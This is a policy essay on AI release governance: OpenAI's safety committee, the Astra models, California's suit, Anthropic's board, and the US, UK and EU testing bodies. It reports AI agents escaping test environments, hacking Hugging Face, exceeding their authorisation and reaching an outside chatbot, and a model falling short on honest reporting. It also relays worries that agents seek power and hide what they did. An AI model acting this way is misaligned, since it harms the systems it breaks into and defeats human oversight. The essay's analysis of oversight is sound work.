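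Kolter gave more detail under oath in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, which grew out of co-founder Elon Musk's opposition to OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, and had held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

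The SSC's two requests for delays are the best evidence so far that it has some influence, and they partly answer Weissman, because a committee that only ratified management's plans would not have made them. The delays caused by questions also matter, because an outsider who counted only formal vetoes would have missed them.

However, Kolter did not say in his testimony which models were delayed, for how long, or whether they changed as a result. He also spoke of requesting delays, although the memorandum lets the committee require them. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it had asked only for things they could easily accept, such as waiting two weeks for more test data, and not for something like shelving the company's best model. There is still no public case in which the committee and Altman clearly disagreed about a release and the committee prevailed.

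The Hugging Face incident arose during testing, when there was no release for the SSC to halt. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and on 9 July the agents began the actions that led to the break-in. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

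OpenAI has since given the SSC oversight of its investigation into the attack, which is a sensible job for the committee but could not have prevented the attack.

### The two Astra decisions

Kolter testified in May, three months before OpenAI raised its concerns about GPT-6 Astra, so the two delays he described almost certainly involved other models. OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee did about Astra.

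We can infer from the memorandum that the SSC either approved the release on 3 September or had a chance to object and didn't, if it has the approval right that OpenAI promised and if releasing a model with Critical cyber capabilities counts as a safety decision. It is hard to see how such a release wouldn't count. But we can't infer whether the committee changed anything, such as who could use Astra's most advanced cyber features.

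OpenAI decided on 28 September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and authorisation, or for reporting its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports Jain's view that an agent that keeps going when a task gets difficult may be more willing to get round a restriction. OpenAI wants its agents to be persistent, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models.

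Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Neither account mentions the SSC, and no public evidence shows that it took part. From what is known, OpenAI's managers stopped the model after staff objected to it, possibly before the committee had anything to decide.

In one sense this is how the chain ought to work, since a problem that managers deal with early never has to reach the board. But it is weak evidence that any review body had influence. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing an agent that did not reliably respect its limits would have been awkward at that moment, whatever the reviewers thought. Managers may also have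 expected the SSC to refuse, in which case it influenced the decision without acting, but nobody at OpenAI has suggested this in public.

The decision also depended on managers being willing to listen. Jain is a company employee, and the previous head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. A different head of safety systems, or a chief executive under more commercial pressure, might have released the model.

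| Step in OpenAI's chain | Formal power | Basis of the power | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses risks and recommends safeguards | Company policy | OpenAI has not disclosed its advice on either Astra model |
| Chief executive or a designated alternative | Decides whether to release | Company policy | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Board resolution, contract and the 2025 memorandum | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 |

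### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could soon cause a catastrophe, joined the SSC between the two Astra decisions. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the business, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a director of the Foundation only, with a non-voting observer's seat on the business's board.

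Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business. Under its agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to ensure that at least one director besides Kolter served only the Foundation. When Not For Private Gain published its report, OpenAI had not yet designated anyone. Christiano fits Delaware's version of the requirement. California's version calls for a "current" director of the Foundation, which, read strictly, could mean someone already on its board in October 2025. Insisting on this would be a little perverse, since a newcomer is likely to be more independent.

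Christiano also works for the US government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He has promised to recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI. He has also promised to stay out of all model evaluations, presumably because a test of a competitor's model could affect OpenAI too. This deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but it also means CAISI loses his help with evaluating frontier models, which had been a large part of his work there.

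In a statement on why he joined, Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three years. He describes these figures as rough personal beliefs, not the output of a model. They imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the annual risk to grow.

Christiano thinks that once AI systems can do all of AI research, better systems would produce further improvements faster, and the following six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade or so. He also worries about developers training AI agents by rewarding them for results, because an agent trained to get as much reward as possible might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done. He thinks recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical concern.

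He doesn't believe that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he did not intend his appointment as an endorsement or criticism of its safety practices. He thinks a single developer can do a lot without waiting for others, by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks. But he thinks an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries.

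Christiano's appointment gives the committee technical knowledge that most of its original members lacked. His concerns are well known, so his support for a release would be informative, but managers may easily dismiss his objections because they expect them. He is also only one member of the committee, which would have to act as a body to halt a release.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. He then served a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

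The complaint contains two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, which in Californian law is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the testing's potential harm outweighs its social value.

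Bonta's office says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not necessarily all successful cyberattacks. The company had publicly reported 27 such losses of control by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a human reviewer stepped in.

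If that account is accurate, it illustrates why the power to halt releases is not enough. A part-time committee could not have responded within two hours. It could only have insisted beforehand that such an alert should stop a run automatically.

OpenAI disputes much of the case but not the attack itself, which it has described at length and called a "warning shot". Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These are statements to the press rather than a formal defence in court.

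The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. In the complaint, Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. CyberScoop quoted this passage, and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) repeats it. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

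| What California alleges | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" | It acknowledges the attack and says it has since strengthened its safeguards |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times | It has not identified another incident as severe as Hugging Face |
| It misled the public about the safety of its testing | It says its response has been "extensive and transparent" |
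| It obstructed the state's investigation | It denies this and says it briefed the state several times |

No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, and the accounts of the complaint by IBTimes UK and the Associated Press do not mention it. Bonta negotiated the memorandum himself, and a coalition of more than 50 organisations had urged him in May to revisit the deal, as the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) records. But it would be difficult to sue on, because he would have to show, for example, that directors had put money ahead of the mission, or that OpenAI had denied the SSC a power it was entitled to. Under the Unfair Competition Law he can rely on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did. The memorandum also sets no penalties. It leaves his other legal rights intact, so he could presumably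 bring a claim under it later if he found the evidence.

California's suit names as defendants both the business and the Foundation, the charity whose committee is supposed to oversee safety. The penalties could be small compared with the Foundation's stake in the business, which is worth nearly $200 billion. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both. A court could count violations in other ways, such as by each misleading statement, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through misconduct.

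A court order might matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring of agents and add other safeguards. Ho also expects discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. It might reveal what managers told the SSC before the attack, which would be some of the best evidence yet on whether the committee works. If OpenAI settles first, much of that evidence may never become public.

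### Release decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, relies more on who sits on its board than on a power to stop a particular release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose four of the company's seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Neither arrangement specifies who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board.

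Boards usually leave operating decisions to managers, so unless the board has reserved release decisions for itself, management would normally make them. The directors could still step in because they have authority over the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they would need to know about the release in time and be willing to overrule him. The trust's influence is less direct because it can act only by replacing directors.

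Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to a Reuters report that KSL published. Narasimhan's experience seems relevant because drug companies need regulators' approval before they can sell a product. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, and Reuters' account of the filing does not mention any power to halt a release. On the public evidence, Anthropic's committee has less formal authority than OpenAI's, although it could have more influence in practice if Amodei listens to it.

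Anthropic has also relaxed a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs according to how dangerous it is. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for this change is that the world may end up no safer if a careful developer pauses while a less careful one continues. But the change gives internal reviewers less power. Under the old pledge, a finding that safeguards were inadequate was supposed to be enough to stop work. Now someone also has to judge how far ahead the company is, and safety reviewers have no special expertise in that. The people who know most about competitors are likely to be the researchers and executives trying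 to stay ahead of them.

Under OpenAI's memorandum, the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can, at least on paper, stop a model that meets the company's thresholds, whereas Anthropic may keep developing a model without the safeguards that its policy once treated as essential.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

A government would struggle to get a similar memorandum from most other developers. Bonta and Jennings had leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure, and Google, Meta and xAI have no charitable parent whose assets an attorney general could protect. Internal reviewers at those companies therefore depend more on company rules.

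Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council makes recommendations, so it is closer to the SAG than to the SSC. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Even if either company gave a board committee the power to halt a release, the committee's members would depend on that controlling shareholder for their seats.

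## Government AI safety bodies and the advisers around the leader

Government testers are more independent of AI companies than internal reviewers are, because Zuckerberg or Musk could probably get rid of an internal reviewer who annoyed him but cannot dismiss a civil servant. However, government testers work for a head of government, who has his own advisers and may care more about growth or beating China than about test results. The United States is the most important case, because most of the leading developers are American and several people close to President Trump have had strong views on AI.

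### What CAISI can and can't do

The main American AI testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The department set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order by President Biden. Congress did not create it, so a later administration could change its mission without asking Congress.

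On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the Trump administration was renaming the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) compares the two missions. The old institute was supposed to advance the science of AI safety with academics and civil society groups. CAISI is "industry's primary point of contact" in government. It studies security threats and compares American models with foreign ones, and it is also meant to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

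These jobs can conflict. If CAISI published a finding that a leading American model was dangerous, foreign regulators could cite it to justify restricting that model. But this administration is probably more willing to listen to an office that works on security and competition than to one with "safety" in its name. The office's focus had begun to narrow before Trump returned. Oduro, who works at the research group Data & Society, attended a NIST workshop in November 2023 that proposed a working group on society and technology. The proposed group later became one on safety and security.

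OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI test their models, and an executive order of June 2026 now provides for tests before release. Participation is still voluntary, according to *US recommendation to AI companies on reporting cybersecurity incidents*, an Arabic article in Shorouk News that relays a Bloomberg report. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. It does not name CAISI as the reviewer, though another Commerce office seems unlikely to have done the work.

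CAISI can't demand access to a model or order a delay in its release, so a company can decline a review, or accept one and release the model whatever the testers find.

CAISI has still changed some products. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. Together, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This counts as influence under the definition used so far, since OpenAI had not found the flaws itself. But the repair was quick, and any company would want to protect its users from hacking, so the case is poor evidence of what OpenAI would do if CAISI asked it to hold back its best model for three months.

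CAISI's position inside the government is not very secure either. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the original institute, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. The office also lost much of Paul Christiano's help with evaluations when he joined OpenAI's board. It reports through NIST to the commerce secretary, so it needs the secretary's interest to get its findings to the president.

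### Sacks, Huang and Clayton

In December 2024 Trump announced that David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, would be his AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy across departments. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Sacks left the post in 2026 when his term as a special government employee, a temporary role, ran out. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which writes reports for the president.

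Press accounts of Sacks's views seem to conflict. Curi puts him among the officials who worry that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition among developers. But KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, an NPR report, says he backed the warnings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei and the idea of slowing down. Both accounts could be right. Sacks told the lab leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", so he seems to accept a slowdown that companies choose but object to one that the government imposes.

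Jensen Huang advised Trump while running Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits him with helping to reverse the administration's ban on chip sales to China in 2025. This is better evidence of influence than anything public about CAISI, because the president changed a policy he had already adopted. Other people may have argued for the same change, and Trump may have wanted something from China in return, so we can't tell how much of it was due to Huang.

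Huang had an obvious interest in the outcome. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8% of the total. By Myers's argument about biased advice, Trump should have learned almost nothing from hearing that Huang favoured selling chips. Huang could still have given him useful information about the market, such as how quickly Chinese firms were catching up, but an official with no stake in the answer would have been a safer source for that too.

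In mid-September 2026, Huang also put Trump on speakerphone at a technology summit in Los Angeles, and Trump called fears about AI "all a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. It would be unfair to blame Huang for the remark, but a government tester with alarming results has no comparable access to the president.

The New York Times reported on 29 October that American officials knew of Huang's relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry denied this. Huang resigned on 12 November after a second report, about a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Observer notes that nobody has accused Huang or Nvidia of illegal sales, though the Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed over possible chip smuggling.

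Officials with access to secrets must go through security vetting and declare their financial interests. An outsider who advises a president by telephone may do neither, so his advice can be a security problem even if he is honest. His influence can also end suddenly. Trump called Huang "an honorable guy" four days before he resigned. CAISI has had much less influence than Huang did, but it has survived a change of president, though with a new name and a different mission.

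The third adviser, Jay Clayton, became director of national intelligence on 3 August 2026 and oversees the American intelligence agencies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution, including more than three years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He is not an AI researcher. He has publicly argued against pausing AI development on the grounds that other countries would continue, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

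Some people close to Trump have supported oversight. Curi reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes to encourage some of it, including the voluntary model reviews. CAISI's testing may therefore have depended partly on their support. Wiles has since left, and Stephen Miller is now chief of staff, according to Drudge Retort's *Trump Considered Firing Howard Lutnick*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal article. If Miller cares less about the reviews than she did, CAISI could lose influence without any change to its mandate.

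### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. (Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who is in charge of technology at the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that the group answers to Trump and to Wiles, his chief of staff at the time.

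The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter covers existing ways of reporting hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. By late November the force had not published its report.

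Although the task force has a written charter, it is closer to a group of executive advisers than to a review body. The president chose its leaders, who have other full-time jobs in his administration, and he can dismiss them or disband the group. It has no independent mandate to assess anything. However, some of its leaders have enforcement powers in their main jobs. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Ferguson could therefore help decide on a recommendation and then enforce the law himself.

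The Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its AI cases and to be its main contact with Clayton's group. The aims described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) are mostly to protect American technology and to prevent foreign states, criminals and dishonest companies from misusing it. An AI company whose agents escape during a test might fall under "other unlawful conduct", but it is not the obvious target.

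The force's approach to the companies changed within a month. In October its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" from the companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. On 12 November, at another meeting, officials urged federal agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, so that companies would report them more readily. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, calls this a shift from threats towards incentives.

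The change can be defended because a government that learns about incidents only from companies may well hear about more of them if it promises not to punish those companies. Aviation regulators have long protected pilots who report their own mistakes, but those pilots also work under mandatory safety rules. By mid-November, the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting for AI developers, so a company could choose not to report incidents.

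CAISI has no visible leading role in this work. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. Michael runs the force's committee on incident reporting, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure such as power and banking, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. The closest link is Lutnick, who attended the November meeting and discussed pre-release tests with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. CAISI may be advising the force on technical matters in private, but the administration gave the main study of AI risk to another body.

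### When an adviser leads the risk study

At its first meeting, the force asked PCAST for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks (those from technology with both peaceful and harmful applications), and "model control and accountability". The next day, Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead a risk study, presumably the same one.

This makes it more likely that someone in the White House will read the report. Many expert panels write careful reports that nobody in power reads, but Sacks knows the president and most of the people who would have to act. Trump also can't easily dismiss the findings as the work of hostile outsiders. Letterie and Swank's point about persuading a sceptical parliament also applies to Congress. If a man known for opposing regulation concluded that some was necessary, reluctant Republicans would have reason to listen.

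The opposite conclusion, that the risks are manageable and companies can handle them voluntarily, would be much less informative coming from Sacks's council because it is roughly what he already thought. He also helped shape the policy whose risks he is now assessing. Altman was in a similar position when he sat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Unlike a private conversation, PCAST is subject to federal law that generally requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership and hold open meetings, so outsiders may find out who gave evidence and whether any members disagreed. However, the president appoints the members and can shut down the council, much as Nixon did with his science advisers. PCAST also has no power over companies, so it can't make them hand over a model.

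A co-chair who used to be the president's adviser can therefore increase a council's influence while making its judgment less independent. PCAST may have gained influence mainly because Sacks joined it. He had lost his official post and the job of AI czar had gone to Clayton, but the administration still chose him to lead the study. This suggests that Trump's trust in him mattered more than either title, though PCAST is an obvious place to send a scientific question, and the administration might have sent this one there under any chairman.

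The council could reduce the problem simply by publishing CAISI's test results alongside its own conclusions. Readers who distrusted Sacks could then see what the models had done.

### The case for coordination and the case for an independent assessor

The administration has a serious argument for managing AI policy centrally. Before October, different departments worked on cyberattacks, export controls, model testing and consumer protection with little coordination. A company with a dangerous incident might have had to call several agencies, none of which would have had all the relevant information. The force brings them together under a man whose job already includes making rival intelligence agencies cooperate.

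Kupor also told Curi that a fixed set of rules would assume a "static set of knowledge" and could have unintended consequences. This is partly fair, because the models are changing fast. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was out of date after 17 months. But it is mainly a reason not to write detailed technical requirements into a statute. Congress could give an office the power to inspect models and let it decide how, as it does with many other agencies whose subjects change.

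Drawing on his previous career, Clayton pointed to finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. The comparison doesn't entirely help the administration, because those regulators can demand records and impose penalties, which is partly why banks cooperate with them.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government and others with a stake in the technology.

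Critics mainly complain that coordination does not establish whether a model is safe. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the new role would have, or whether it would include setting safety standards and reviewing the most advanced models. Oduro criticizes CAISI more broadly, arguing that an office that mainly serves industry and security agencies may miss harms, such as discrimination, that neither is looking for.

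The record of voluntary disclosure supports the critics. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of further escapes by AI agents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that they often did so weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the escapes. A coordinator can organize a response only to incidents the government knows about. An independent assessor with a right of access might have found some of these escapes earlier.

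Independence has drawbacks too. An assessor who can't be fired might be too cautious, and voters would have no good way to correct that. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a president would also learn little from a body with very different aims, however much it knew. These are reasons to leave the final decision with elected politicians, but an assessor could still test models and publish the results without any say over releases. The administration could keep the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and still protect CAISI's mandate and budget by law. It has not proposed this, perhaps because it regards even an independent testing office as a first step towards regulation.

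Democrats are due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, about a month before the force has to finish. They could hold hearings on its report and try to pass a law, although Trump could veto it.

### The White House Accord and a federal bill

Trump has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, at a White House lunch, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that deals with the results. Their executives also promised to meet regularly to agree on best practice, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

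The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump calls it "morally binding". In early October, the Super Intelligence Force had no announced role in carrying it out. By mid-October, Clayton and Cairncross were leading a working group on this, and in November Clayton said he was working with the signatories on common standards and that more companies might join. Nobody has announced what would happen to a company that broke its promises.

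The auditors have the fairly narrow job of assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to the published text reported in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The companies also undertook to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That commitment would cover the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not intend. It would not obviously cover a model like Astra, which works exactly as designed and is dangerous because it works so well. An auditor could approve such a model without asking whether the company should release it.

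Kupor and other officials argue that the arrangement is stronger than it looks. Once an outside auditor has reported a serious problem to the board, the directors can't later claim they didn't know. If the company has sold shares to the public and told investors that all was well, shareholders or the SEC could sue. Officials think this threat could be as effective as traditional oversight.

The threat of legal action under securities law could certainly make directors take safety more seriously. But securities law mainly protects investors from being misled, so a company that told its shareholders a model was dangerous could satisfy the law and still release it. The threat also works best when the danger would reduce the share price. Directors who don't want to know about problems might even choose an auditor who asks fewer questions.

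The accord adds little to the formal power of OpenAI's existing board committee, which can already halt a release. It could matter more at Meta or xAI, where a serious board committee on AI safety would be a real change, even under a controlling shareholder. Some states are also passing their own audit laws, which companies will have to obey whether or not they signed the accord.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that, unlike the accord, would let a court order a company to halt training, but only at the commerce secretary's request. There is a reasonable case for these limits. Halting a training run could cost a company a lot of money, so it makes sense to require evidence and let the company respond before a judge. Leaving the request to the secretary, rather than to the unelected staff of a testing office, means that Congress could question him and the president could replace him if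 he used the power badly.

The weakness of this design is that CAISI would have no veto of its own. It could make a better-informed case for one, but even if it found a serious danger, it would still have to persuade the secretary to go to court. His department also promotes American business, and a president who had promised never to hold back the AI industry would probably make his opposition known.

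A current dispute over chips shows how this could go wrong. Bessent has blamed Lutnick's department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, and Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, says Lutnick "repeatedly ignored warnings" that people were smuggling American AI chips to China. Trump has defended Lutnick, saying he is doing a "very good job", according to The News International's *Howard Lutnick's $25mn donation reportedly led to Trump dropping plans*. Whether or not Cotton is right, only Lutnick could have made the decision. The bill would be safer if a second official, or CAISI itself, could also go to court if the secretary refused or did not answer within a few days.

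### AISI and the EU's scientific panel

Britain's AISI has powers similar to CAISI's but a different relationship with the head of government. The EU has given its experts a legal way to issue warnings.

| Body | Created by | What it can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | Warn the company and the government |
| AISI | UK ministers | Warn the company and the government, and publish its findings |
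| EU scientific panel | EU law | Send a formal alert to the AI Office, which has enforcement powers |
| Super Intelligence Force | President Trump | Make recommendations, or ask its leaders' own agencies to act |

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a government taskforce in 2023, and ministers changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, four months before its American counterpart dropped the word. No statute gives AISI a right to see models or a veto over their release, so it depends on agreements with developers. It publishes much of its research, including results from tests of leading models. Publication partly substitutes for a veto, because a company that ignored a public warning would have to explain why to customers and journalists. But companies give access voluntarily and can withdraw it, which may encourage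 the testers to be tactful.

AISI's findings have changed what companies do. In the same account that described CAISI's work, OpenAI said the British team had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on ways to get around its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, while others changed how OpenAI enforced its policies or helped it train the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. These changes are more substantial than a one-day repair, since such safeguards can also block legitimate users, which is a disadvantage for the company. They concern how OpenAI released its models, and do not show that AISI persuaded it to withhold one.

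In 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, chose Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, as his AI adviser. She moved from the testing office to advising the leader, nearly the reverse of Sacks, who went from advising the leader to chairing a council that assesses risk. An adviser who has seen the test results can explain them to the prime minister in person. Lindemann got R. V. Jones a hearing with Churchill in a similar way, but with less technical knowledge of the subject. The arrangement depends on the prime minister's goodwill, and his successor could choose an investor instead.

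The EU's scientific panel has a firmer legal basis because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires the European Commission to set it up. The Commission chooses the members, who must be independent of AI developers and experts on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The panel's most important power is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models.

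The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the developer. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself, after informing a board of member-state representatives. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and ultimately to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf.

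The European panel's experts can raise a concern without being asked and send it to an office with the power to act. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, has a consultative role and is supposed to give its view when management brings it a model. But under the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it can also do nothing. An alert could also come late, since developers don't need the panel's approval before releasing a model.

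The Commission could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so the panel's alerts have been able to lead to a recall or other order for only a few months. The first alert about a popular American model will be a hard test for the Commission, which will have to weigh its own experts' judgment against the risk of a trade dispute with an American president who calls such fears a hoax.

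## How decisions avoid a required review

Most review bodies have to wait until someone brings them a decision, and a leader who would rather not hear from them can often make sure that nobody does. The body keeps all its formal powers, so people who read only its mandate won't notice the change. This has happened in the British and American governments, and it may have come close to happening at OpenAI. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, can send an alert about a model without being asked.

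### Declaring a release exempt

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, says Sam Altman told her the company's legal department had decided that one model didn't have to go through the board. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4. OpenAI announced it on 6 November 2023, eleven days before its directors dismissed Altman.

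Murati gave this account under oath, in a video deposition that jurors in *Musk v. Altman* watched in May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Kwon had told her on Slack that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

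According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's testimony contradicts part of this, because she said the board did review the model. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had included the episode in a long memo to the independent directors. But he said in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board, and that he had relied on what Murati told him.

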